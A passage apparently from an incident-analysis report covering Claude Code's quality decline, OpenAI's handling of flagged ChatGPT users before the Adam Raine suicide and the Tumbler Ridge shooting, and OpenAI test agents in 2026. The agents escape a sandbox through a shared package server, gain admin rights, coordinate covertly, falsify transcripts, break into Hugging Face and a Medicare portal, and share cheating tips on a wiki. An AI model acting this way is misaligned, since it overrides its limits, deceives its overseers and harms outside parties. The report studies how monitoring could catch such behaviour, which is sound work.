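The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test because it appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Many employees used a different version of Claude Code from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One experiment suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week.

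Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the word limits. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and measured the effect with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A single bad result among many could be chance, but that is less likely when it appears in two models. Anthropic withdrew the word-limit line immediately.

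The 3% figure covers only one line of text on one evaluation, not the whole decline. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) cites a much larger figure from Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec. His team measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code, counting defects, security problems and unfinished tasks. The two figures differ too much to show how bad the decline was for a typical user.

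### Did the first remedies fail?

After the 2025 episode, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluations on the systems that serve customers, and better tools for investigating users' reports. In 2026 it could immediately rule out a fault in the layer that had failed before. The new evaluations may have helped, although Anthropic does not say so.

They were less likely to catch the new faults, which came from a default setting, the handling of old sessions and a line of instructions. For example, an evaluation can run on the right servers all day without leaving any session idle for an hour. Similarly, checks on data files would not have covered the part of the system where Cloudflare's December outage began.

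Anthropic's handling of complaints had improved less. According to both postmortems, the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation, and evaluations did not confirm them at first. The company could act quickly when it found a cause. In a discussion of a daily benchmark, Thariq, of the Claude Code team, confirmed that a fault introduced on 26 January 2026 was gone two days later.

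The April 2026 remedies fit the later faults more closely. Anthropic will have more employees use the public version of Claude Code, run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every system prompt change, and gradually release changes that might reduce intelligence. But a gradual release helps only if someone can measure quality in the first group. Anthropic was already releasing changes to small groups first in 2025, and the faults still got through.

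Anthropic also plans to give its AI code reviewer access to more of the relevant code. When it tested the reviewer on the changes that had caused trouble, Opus 4.7 found the deletion bug and Opus 4.6 did not. The result is promising, but the test covered only changes already known to be faulty, so it did not measure the reviewer's false alarm rate.

### Testing a rise in complaints

As with Waymo's school-bus violations, the first step is to divide the number of complaints by usage, since Claude was gaining users rapidly in early 2026. The next step is to compare that rate with its past variation, including the jumps that follow a new release or a popular post.

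A fault that affects only a few servers can still be invisible in the total number of complaints. Suppose that people have a million sessions with Claude a day and normally complain in 4 of every 10,000, or 400 times a day. A fault then triples the complaint rate on servers that handle 0.8% of the sessions. The total rises to about 406, which engineers wouldn't notice because it normally varies by about 20 from day to day. But the faulty servers get about 10 complaints instead of the usual 3, which would happen by chance on only about one day in 600.

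Engineers who watch 100 groups of servers would therefore get a false alarm about once every six days, which is tolerable if they respond to each alarm by reading ten conversations. The method works only if each complaint includes a record of the server and software version involved.

Publicity raises the number of complaints even when quality hasn't changed. *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that Laurenzo's analysis drew more than 2,200 reactions and 293 comments within days. Readers of such a post may start to see mistakes they would previously have ignored as signs of a decline. They may also send in useful examples, so it would be a mistake to ignore every complaint that arrives after a post spreads. In the example above, users don't know which server they are on, so a popular post might triple complaints on every server, and the rate on the faulty ones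 would still be three times the rate elsewhere.

That comparison needs a group of users the fault has not affected. When Anthropic lowered the default effort for everyone, the only comparison group left was users who had chosen another setting, and they probably differed from other users in many ways. A gradual release solves this by keeping some users on the old version for a while.

The content of complaints also matters. A handful of reports of a Thai word in the middle of an English answer would justify an investigation, because that should almost never happen, whereas every week somebody posts that "Claude got dumber." Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

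OpenAI used several of these methods in October 2025, after complaints about its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI linked each report to the hardware involved and encouraged users to send more, so that unusual numbers from any group of machines would stand out. Encouraging reports also makes it impossible to compare the new total with the old one. OpenAI employees switched to the same setup as customers, about six months before Anthropic promised to have more of its own staff do the same. The team found several small faults and no single large one. One was a bug that made Codex change language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

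Complaints reach a company late, or not at all, when nobody is watching the model work. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious in a live session but can go unnoticed in an automated process until several tasks later.

Nobody has published what share of waves of user complaints reflect a real problem (their precision). Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, wrote that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. In August 2024, after a popular Reddit post about Claude's decline, Anthropic said its initial investigation had found no widespread problem and it had not changed the model or the systems running it (statement reproduced in Willison, 2024). The waves of complaints in August 2025 and March 2026, however, were well founded.

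Even a careful investigation can miss a real fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer johnzfitch traced a fault in how Codex ran other programs to a version released on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published the findings of its investigation into user complaints. OpenAI fixed the fault in January 2026, the day after johnzfitch reported the cause. The fault can't explain complaints from September, but it may explain some of the later ones, which OpenAI had investigated without finding it.

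## ChatGPT: flagged conversations before deaths

OpenAI runs software that checks ChatGPT users' messages for signs of danger, and it reportedly flagged two users months before people died. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026.

A flag marks a message or an account as possibly dangerous. It does not mean that a person has read it.

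### Adam Raine

Both sides in the lawsuit over Adam's death accept that he talked to ChatGPT about suicide, but they disagree about whether ChatGPT contributed to his death. The publicly available numbers on flags come from his parents' side.

The *First Amended Complaint*, which Edelson PC filed in San Francisco for Adam's family, alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored each of his messages and images for the probability that it involved self-harm. According to the complaint, the software flagged 377 messages, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The number flagged rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The complaint says that OpenAI's systems produced the scores as Adam wrote. If the lawyers instead obtained them later by running his messages through the public version of the tool, the figures would show what OpenAI could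 have seen, not what it did see. OpenAI's logs could confirm when the messages were scored.

The rise in flags is harder to interpret because Adam was also using ChatGPT far more. According to the complaint, he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April, so flagged messages may have made up only about 1% of the total even at the end. Dividing by usage makes sense for complaints about a product, but the weekly count was probably the better signal here, because a distressed teenager's growing usage may itself be a sign of trouble.

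A single message was a much worse indicator than the conversation history. According to the complaint, the last image Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm, even though months of earlier conversations made its meaning plain. Software that scores each item separately can miss one that is alarming only in context.

The complaint's account of the flags does not mention any employee reviewing them. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, and that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's plans and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said that Adam had told ChatGPT of suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it (Claims Journal,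 2025).

Months of conversations could contain both the referrals and the encouragement. Adam died 13 days before OpenAI began releasing its flattering GPT-4o update, so that update did not contribute to his death. His parents, however, accuse the earlier version of flattery too.

OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal. In a December update to *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company said the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. A year later, 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI were before the San Francisco court, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) says the families are still learning whether they can hold the company legally responsible.

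### Tumbler Ridge

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers. The reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it, because it had found no "credible and imminent planning".

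The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits claim that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the shooter's account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). OpenAI has said that it considered doing so. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* quotes the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirming that OpenAI contacted police after the attack.

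Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name had become public. The ban therefore made her no less dangerous and deprived OpenAI of useful information, since anyone who reviewed the second account would have seen a user with no history of violations.

| | Adam Raine | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|
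| What the software flagged | 377 messages about self-harm (alleged) | One account, for possible violent activity (confirmed by OpenAI) |
| When | By December 2024, and until April 2025 (alleged) | June 2025 |
| Who reviewed it | The complaint names nobody | OpenAI staff, two of whom wanted to contact the authorities (alleged) |
| What followed | More than 100 suggestions to seek help (OpenAI's count); no conversation stopped (alleged) | A ban, no report to police, and a second account |
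| Lead time | About four months | About eight months |

The warning came eight months before the attack, but OpenAI's rule made it hard to use. A company that reports only imminent threats will leave most early signals unreported, because an attack eight months away is not imminent. The reviewers may have been right in June 2025 that she was not about to attack anyone, in which case they correctly applied a flawed rule.

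O'Leary wrote, with hindsight, that OpenAI would report the same account under its current criteria, which no longer require a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. The company had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter. The letter does not say when the new criteria took effect, but if it was before February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned and perhaps called the police in time.

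Victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district have brought 41 lawsuits in a US federal court in California, alleging that OpenAI should have warned the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, accused the company of walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). According to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI argued in September that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. On 18 November it asked the judge to dismiss them all, arguing that it had no duty to warn and that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots.

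The public may soon be able to check some of these claims. On 3 December, the judge ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's chat logs on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had wanted to keep the logs sealed. They could show how much information the reviewers had, but the public would need the reviewers' notes to learn how the reviewers interpreted it.

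### How many people would a flag cover?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* reports more than 700 million weekly users that September. A flag that identified these people without error would therefore mark about 1,050,000 of them every week.

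Far fewer users die by suicide than talk to ChatGPT about it. Adam's father told a US Senate committee that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had estimated that 1,500 users a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide and then kill themselves (Raine, 2025). The estimate is rough and probably too high. Around 14,000 people die by suicide worldwide each week, and ChatGPT's users made up a little under a tenth of the world's population. If they die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, about 1,200 users would die this way each week, including those who never mentioned suicide to ChatGPT.

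Even if all 1,500 were among the 1,050,000 people flagged, the flag's precision as a forecast of death within the week would be about 0.14%, or one death per 700 people flagged.

This calculation assumes a flag that detects, without error, whether somebody has written about planning suicide. Most people who write about it do not go on to die by suicide. What happens next can depend on a friend's phone call or a quarrel the following day, and neither appears in the conversation. Better software could read the messages more accurately and still fail to identify which of the 700 was going to die.

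Real software also flags the wrong people. The Raine complaint cites an OpenAI claim that its moderation tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. If this meant that the tool wrongly flagged 0.2% of all other users each week, it would add 1.4 million people, more than the number it flagged correctly.

Precision improves if the forecast covers a longer period and the software keeps flagging the same people. At 1,500 a week, 78,000 users would die in a year. If the software flagged the same 1,050,000 people every week, about 7% of them would die that year. If it flagged entirely new people each week, the figure would stay at 0.14%. The real figure must be between these two, and OpenAI could find it by counting how many different people it flags in a year. A user whom the software has flagged for months, as it allegedly did with Adam, probably deserves more attention than one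 flagged for the first time.

For violence against others, nobody outside OpenAI can do the same calculation, because O'Leary's letter does not give the number of accounts the company's reviewers examined or banned. An automated flag for violent talk probably has even lower precision, because attacks like the one in Tumbler Ridge are far rarer than suicides and many people write violent stories or vent about a boss.

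### What to do about a flag that is usually wrong

A signal that is right about one user in 700 is still worth acting on if the action does little harm to the other 699. Suppose ChatGPT gives every flagged user a helpline number and more careful answers, and this prevents one in 100 of the deaths. A police visit to every flagged user might prevent one in five deaths, but perhaps one visit in 1,000 would end with somebody killed or badly hurt.

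| Invented effects, per week | Helpline and safer replies | Police visits |
|---|---|---|
| People who receive the response | 1,050,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Deaths prevented | 15 | 300 |
| People killed or badly hurt by the response | Close to none | 1,050 |

The police visits prevent 20 times as many deaths but still do more harm than good. On these figures, they would break even only at a precision of 0.5%, meaning that one in 200 flagged people would otherwise die. This calculation excludes the fear and humiliation of the other people visited.

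The mild response, an offer of help, also suits most of the 699, who are in real distress even though they were never going to die that week. The case for a police visit depends much more on the flag correctly predicting a death.

Human review can raise precision enough to justify a stronger response than the helpline. Suppose reviewers escalate 10,000 of the flagged users each week, including 500 of the 1,500 who would die. Precision rises to 5%, and police visits to this group would prevent 100 deaths but badly hurt or kill about 10 people. However, sensitivity falls to a third, and the other 1,000 people at risk still get only the helpline. At five minutes per person, the review would also take about 2,200 full-time staff, who would read the private thoughts of a million people each week.

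Some responses, such as telling a parent, fall between suggesting a helpline and calling the police. If OpenAI's count is right, ChatGPT gave Adam the mildest response, a suggestion to seek help, more than 100 times. The hundredth suggestion probably did little that the first few had not. His age, weeks of flags and a rising count could together have justified calling his parents long before any single message justified calling the police. Calling parents can also go wrong, since some teenagers are in distress because of them.

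### For and against telling the authorities

A report to the police could be valuable even when the company's own evidence is weak. The police can visit the user and look into access to weapons, and they may know about earlier calls to the same address. A flag that means little by itself might mean a lot alongside such a record. A report in June would have given the police about eight months to act before the Tumbler Ridge attack. Whether they would have prevented it is uncertain, because the report would have described a worrying user and no imminent plan.

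Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, argues that the law already required a warning. A California case established that psychotherapists must protect people whom their patients threaten, and Stacey says ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. The comparison also has a practical weakness, because a therapist knows a few dozen patients well and can question them before deciding whether to warn anyone, whereas OpenAI's reviewers read text from strangers, though some users tell ChatGPT more than they would tell a therapist.

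Privacy is the most familiar objection to reporting users. O'Leary cites the privacy of the vast majority who use ChatGPT responsibly, and people tell it things they have told nobody else. If they expect to be reported, some will stop, or move to a chatbot that nobody monitors. They would then lose the helpline and the safer replies, and the company would no longer see the warning signs. Nobody knows how many would do this, but the loss could outweigh the benefit of a few more reports.

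Reports can also be mistaken or cause harm. A novelist's notes can look like a plan, and a teenager may be using somebody else's account. A visit from armed officers can make a mental health crisis worse. In some countries attempting suicide is still a crime, so a report meant to save somebody could lead to their prosecution.

These objections are strongest for suicide, because a wrongful report harms the person it was meant to protect. When a user threatens others, the possible victims have no say in how much risk the company takes with their lives. That is a good reason to accept more false alarms in these cases, provided a person has reviewed the conversation first. The case for sending every automated flag to the police is much weaker. People had reviewed the June 2025 account, and there was a reasonable case for reporting it if two reviewers did recommend contacting the authorities.

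### Rules adopted since the two cases became public

In 2025, OpenAI handled threats to others differently from suicide risk. After the Raine family sued, heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt* reported that conversations suggesting a threat to others could go to human reviewers and then to the police. That September, Adam Raine's father told the Senate that the company called neither parents nor the authorities when users were suicidal.

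That changed for teenagers within weeks. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) says the company may notify parents when its software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. Parents do not see the conversations by default, and OpenAI says it shares only what they or emergency services need to protect the child. Having people review cases first should keep many false alarms from reaching families.

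OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. The criteria are more flexible than they were in June 2025, but they still include the word "imminent", so the difficulty with early signals remains. In some sensitive cases, OpenAI may contact someone else better placed to help.

After the shooting, OpenAI also promised the Canadian government a direct contact for the police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on its software's thresholds. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, complained that the company had given no detailed plan and asked how its reviewers made decisions, according to Global News. By April 2026, Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to OpenAI's protocols and was writing a report on them, according to Solomon (Narcity, *AI safety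 institute looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026).

On 10 June 2026, Canada's government also introduced Bill C-34, which would impose a duty to act responsibly on companies that run chatbots (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). Global News' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) says the bill includes crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. In late September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill or another (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

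Solomon's most useful request may have been that OpenAI apply its new criteria to accounts it had already flagged. He made the request in March 2026 and said Altman had confirmed that this review was under way, according to Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*. A spokesperson did not specifically confirm this when BetaKit asked the company, according to *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. Such a review could find people who are still dangerous. It could also measure the new rule's precision by showing how many past users OpenAI would now report and, with help from the police, how many of them went on to hurt anyone.

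## OpenAI's agents, 2026: unusual actions before the Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into production servers at the AI hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble at least three times in the previous seven weeks. As with the Tumbler Ridge account, people had investigated a warning and decided against the strongest response available.

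### The test and its missing safeguards

The fullest account is OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find weaknesses in software and use them to break in. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. Agents could install approved software from a shared package server, which was connected to the internet.

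OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its products from helping with dangerous hacking, because the filters would have hidden the models' full ability. The agents also lacked the instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI provides in its products. They were therefore running in a research environment, but Hugging Face's servers were in production, and the company had no part in the test.

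A monitor that only reads what agents do can run during a test of hacking ability without changing the result, whereas a filter that blocks attack code would ruin the test. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's reasoning, the text it writes while working through a problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents but did not run on these evaluations.

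### Seven weeks of signals

The first signs appeared in training on 8 May, when OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. It had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it could not open without the internet. The agent persisted, and at one point it tried unsuccessfully to make the package server fetch the documents. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, so the server became a message board for agents that were supposed to work separately. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet through the server. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and found instances of forbidden internet access.

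Also on 26 May, more than six weeks before the intrusion, other agents wrote data to Hugging Face's site using access tokens that its users had left exposed online. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July attack, and does not say that anyone noticed it at the time.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights over the server the previous evening, and they kept using those rights for another week.

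The server failed late on 4 July under the volume of agent activity. The next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt the server. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and had gained access to Hugging Face's systems three days later.

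| First visible | Signal | Who saw it | What followed | Lead time before the breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Messages between agents; forbidden internet access | An internal team | OpenAI does not say | About 46 days |
| 27 June | Scan of the research network | On-call responders | They traced it to an evaluation, which continued | 14 days |
| 5 July | Server outage; unauthorised administrator account | Incident responders | They rebuilt the server; evaluations resumed on 7 July | 6 days |
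| 8 July | Renewed internet access and messages | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | Nothing | 3 days |

### Why each signal looked like a local fault

In May, the team saw an agent behaving oddly. In June, the responders saw a network scan and found its source. In July, they saw a broken server with signs of a break-in and repaired it. These descriptions were correct, but they left out the common cause. The models kept looking for ways around barriers and passed on what they found.

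OpenAI does not explain the June decision. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so the network scan may have looked like part of the exercise even though it targeted OpenAI's own network. The decision might also have been routine. If responders had already traced dozens of harmless alerts to evaluations that month, few people would have stopped work over another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with this alert, but nobody can calculate the precision of such alerts without a count of the harmless alerts.

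The responders in June knew about the message board. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response still did not know about the board or what the messages between agents meant.

Those leaders treated the server as the problem. Rebuilding it erased the message board, but the research model was being trained while the board was in use, and its agents soon built another by a different method. OpenAI could have tested the repair by checking whether agents were still trying to get out. Its timeline records three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July, within 12 hours of the rebuilt server coming online and before the evaluations resumed. Failed attempts are easy to ignore because they do no damage, but they show that the behaviour has survived the repair.

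It is also unclear who could have stopped the work. The on-call staff advised on stopping in June, but OpenAI does not name who made the final decision or who approved the restart on 7 July. OpenAI has promised to clarify who may pause work and who may approve restarting it, which suggests that this was unclear inside the company too.

Nobody seems to have considered the signals together, though they would have been more alarming that way. Suppose that a serious escape follows one week in 1,000, and that each of three signals is ten times as likely in such a week as in an ordinary one. If the signals are independent, one raises the chance of an escape to about 1%, two raise it to 9% and all three raise it to 50%. OpenAI's signals were not independent, because the same behaviour produced all of them, so the real increase would have been smaller.

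On the same day, OpenAI published a technical report concluding that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response and a blog post saying they "should have". The blog post's wording, which implies criticism of OpenAI's staff, seems fairer for the June alert. The responders had already found agents communicating and moving through the network without permission, and pausing the evaluation would only have delayed it.

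### Unusual tool calls as a signal

Every tool call can leave a record that can be checked for warnings. In a hacking test, however, commands that look like an attack are normal, so a monitor that searched for them would raise many false alarms. The destination of a call and the agent's permission to make it are better signals. Examples include a request to a blocked address, a file written to a server meant for downloads, or the use of a password that nobody issued to the agent. Some of these calls will still be harmless. OpenAI found that agents often left notes on shared systems just to aid their own memory.

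The number of unusual calls can be misleading if it ignores their severity. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model. During the run, the more serious kind of unauthorised communication between agents, such as sharing data, rose sharply, but the overall rate stayed roughly constant, so a dashboard of totals would not have shown the rise. Agents also increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. Both trends could have served as leading indicators before the evaluations began, but OpenAI measured them only after the incident.

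Some of the risk was predictable from the tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the discussion. A developer knows before a test starts which tasks are unsolved and how long agents may reason, and could watch those runs more closely.

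Records of tool calls are useful only if agents cannot alter them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the attack for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had used the message board in July joined the attack. Many tried to falsify their own transcripts because they expected an automated scorer to check how they had found their answers. In roughly 7% of the transcripts examined, an agent had falsified parts of the record by making one command look like another. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its monitors read. Both findings can be true if the monitors use a separate record, which would be a good reason to keep one.

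### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real threats from everyday noise in its security signals, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company discovered the intrusion by correlating several of those signals, which OpenAI had failed to do with its own.

The attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face ended it two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually take days. Commercial models refused to process the real attack commands, so the company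 ran a model with downloadable weights on its own machines.

Hugging Face noticed the agents only once they were already inside, so this was outcome monitoring. It still noticed them about a week before OpenAI did. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data had been affected.

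OpenAI's security tool raised its next alert on 19 July because agents had begun attacking OpenAI's own research systems again, not because of the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

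The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders did not begin shutting down the evaluation until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a storage service and took control of a group of research machines.

Reuters' sources, quoted by CTech, said that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once and that staff struggle to follow them all in real time. But Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that analysing agents' logs sounded like "101 of agent monitoring". Software could have checked the material as it arrived, even though there was too much for people to read.

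### Would OpenAI's current monitor have given a day's warning?

OpenAI claims that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July. The first confirmed leak of secrets from a Hugging Face server came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the alert would have left plenty of time to pause an evaluation. It would have come before 04:38 on 10 July, which was about five hours before an agent shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the message board.

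The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote that it was attacking another company with a leaked token, "potentially outside intended scope". A fairly simple monitor could have flagged that statement.

However, OpenAI ran this test after the incident, when it knew what to look for. OpenAI says it used the findings of its investigation to make the monitors it used to review past training better at catching these kinds of behaviour. It does not say whether the system in the claim was also improved with those findings. Detecting one familiar incident is also weak evidence that a monitor would detect a different one.

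OpenAI gives no false alarm rate either. If it ran a million agents a day and the monitor wrongly alerted staff to one run in 10,000, they would receive 100 false alarms a day. At half an hour each, checking them would take 50 hours of work. With one false alarm per million runs, staff would have only one a day to check. OpenAI could measure the actual rate by running the same monitor on records from ordinary weeks, and it may already know the rate, since the monitor is now in use.

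Newer models may be harder to monitor. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested Astra, the model it released next, and found that the model's reasoning could reveal substantially less about misbehaviour. A monitor that works on July's transcripts might therefore miss similar behaviour in Astra. Penalising a model in training for what a monitor flags can make this worse, as a later section explains.

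Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly confirmed the claim. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at the company and looked mostly at 7 to 13 July. Their remit did not include OpenAI's own report or its handling of the incident. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI set those dates, which exclude the signals in May and June. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independently led investigations of serious agent incidents.

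A day's warning is also less than OpenAI already had, since the June alert came 14 days before the breach. Responders correctly identified the source of that alert. Another alarm would have prevented the intrusion only if someone had responded to it differently.

### What was known about other agents before July

There was already public evidence that agents exceed their instructions. In May 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled for a risk assessment, listed 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, mostly Anthropic's, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. In 25 cases the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. Many of the 44 would count in this report as near misses or lesser events, because METR's definition does not require harm.

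The 44 cases cannot show how common such behaviour is, because METR chose the most interesting ones from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 instances of cheating, and relied on companies to reveal the rest. The cases were still a clear general warning, and OpenAI had taken part in the assessment, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR also concluded that routine monitoring could catch all 44 "if applied". Two months later, OpenAI had suitable monitors but was not applying them to the evaluations in question.

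A more specific warning went unseen. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to a timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents released in parliament, the agent had first failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then obtained public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

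The published timeline contains no sign that anyone at OpenAI or in the Australian government knew about this breach before July. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September, the company emailed the agency that runs the portal, but the agency's staff did not see the message until the following afternoon. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported the prime minister's public disclosure later that month.

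The Medicare breach therefore could not have influenced the decisions of 27 June or 7 July, although it happened 22 days before the Hugging Face breach. If a monitor had found it in June, the case for stopping would have been far stronger. Responders could explain a scan of OpenAI's own network as part of a hacking test, but the agent in the Medicare breach had broken into a government system when it had only been asked to research medical spending.

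OpenAI's agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki, to exchange tips on cheating in evaluations, according to researchers whom Nolan cites. The agents made more than 15,000 edits. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. The moderators may have taken this for unusually persistent spam, though about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, which suggested where to complain. OpenAI confirmed the episode in September but did not say when it had learned of it.

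### The new rule for unresolved alarms

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Responders are on call at all hours for the most severe alerts and may end the experiment. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company is also building a way to shut down evaluations automatically when nobody answers an alert.

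If everyone meets these targets, a dangerous run should pause within about an hour of detection. On 19 July, responders took more than five hours to begin stopping the evaluation. Under the new rule, work should also stop when people are unsure, unless somebody can show that it is safe to continue. In June, the evaluation continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it.

Pausing is sensible even when the monitor has low precision, because it is reversible and harms nobody outside the company. In this respect it is more like keeping an old data file at Cloudflare than sending the police to a ChatGPT user's home. But frequent pauses delay research, and colleagues waiting for results may pressure the people who decide whether an alarm is false.

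The new rule's effect depends largely on what responders count as a false alarm. The alert of 27 June was accurate, and responders traced the scan to a specific evaluation. Under the new rule, someone could still close such an alert within 30 minutes by calling the scan normal behaviour for a hacking test. To prevent this, OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a barrier and unauthorised coordination between agents. With such a list, responders could not have let the scan continue just because they knew which evaluation had caused it.

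## What incident databases and studies of many incidents show

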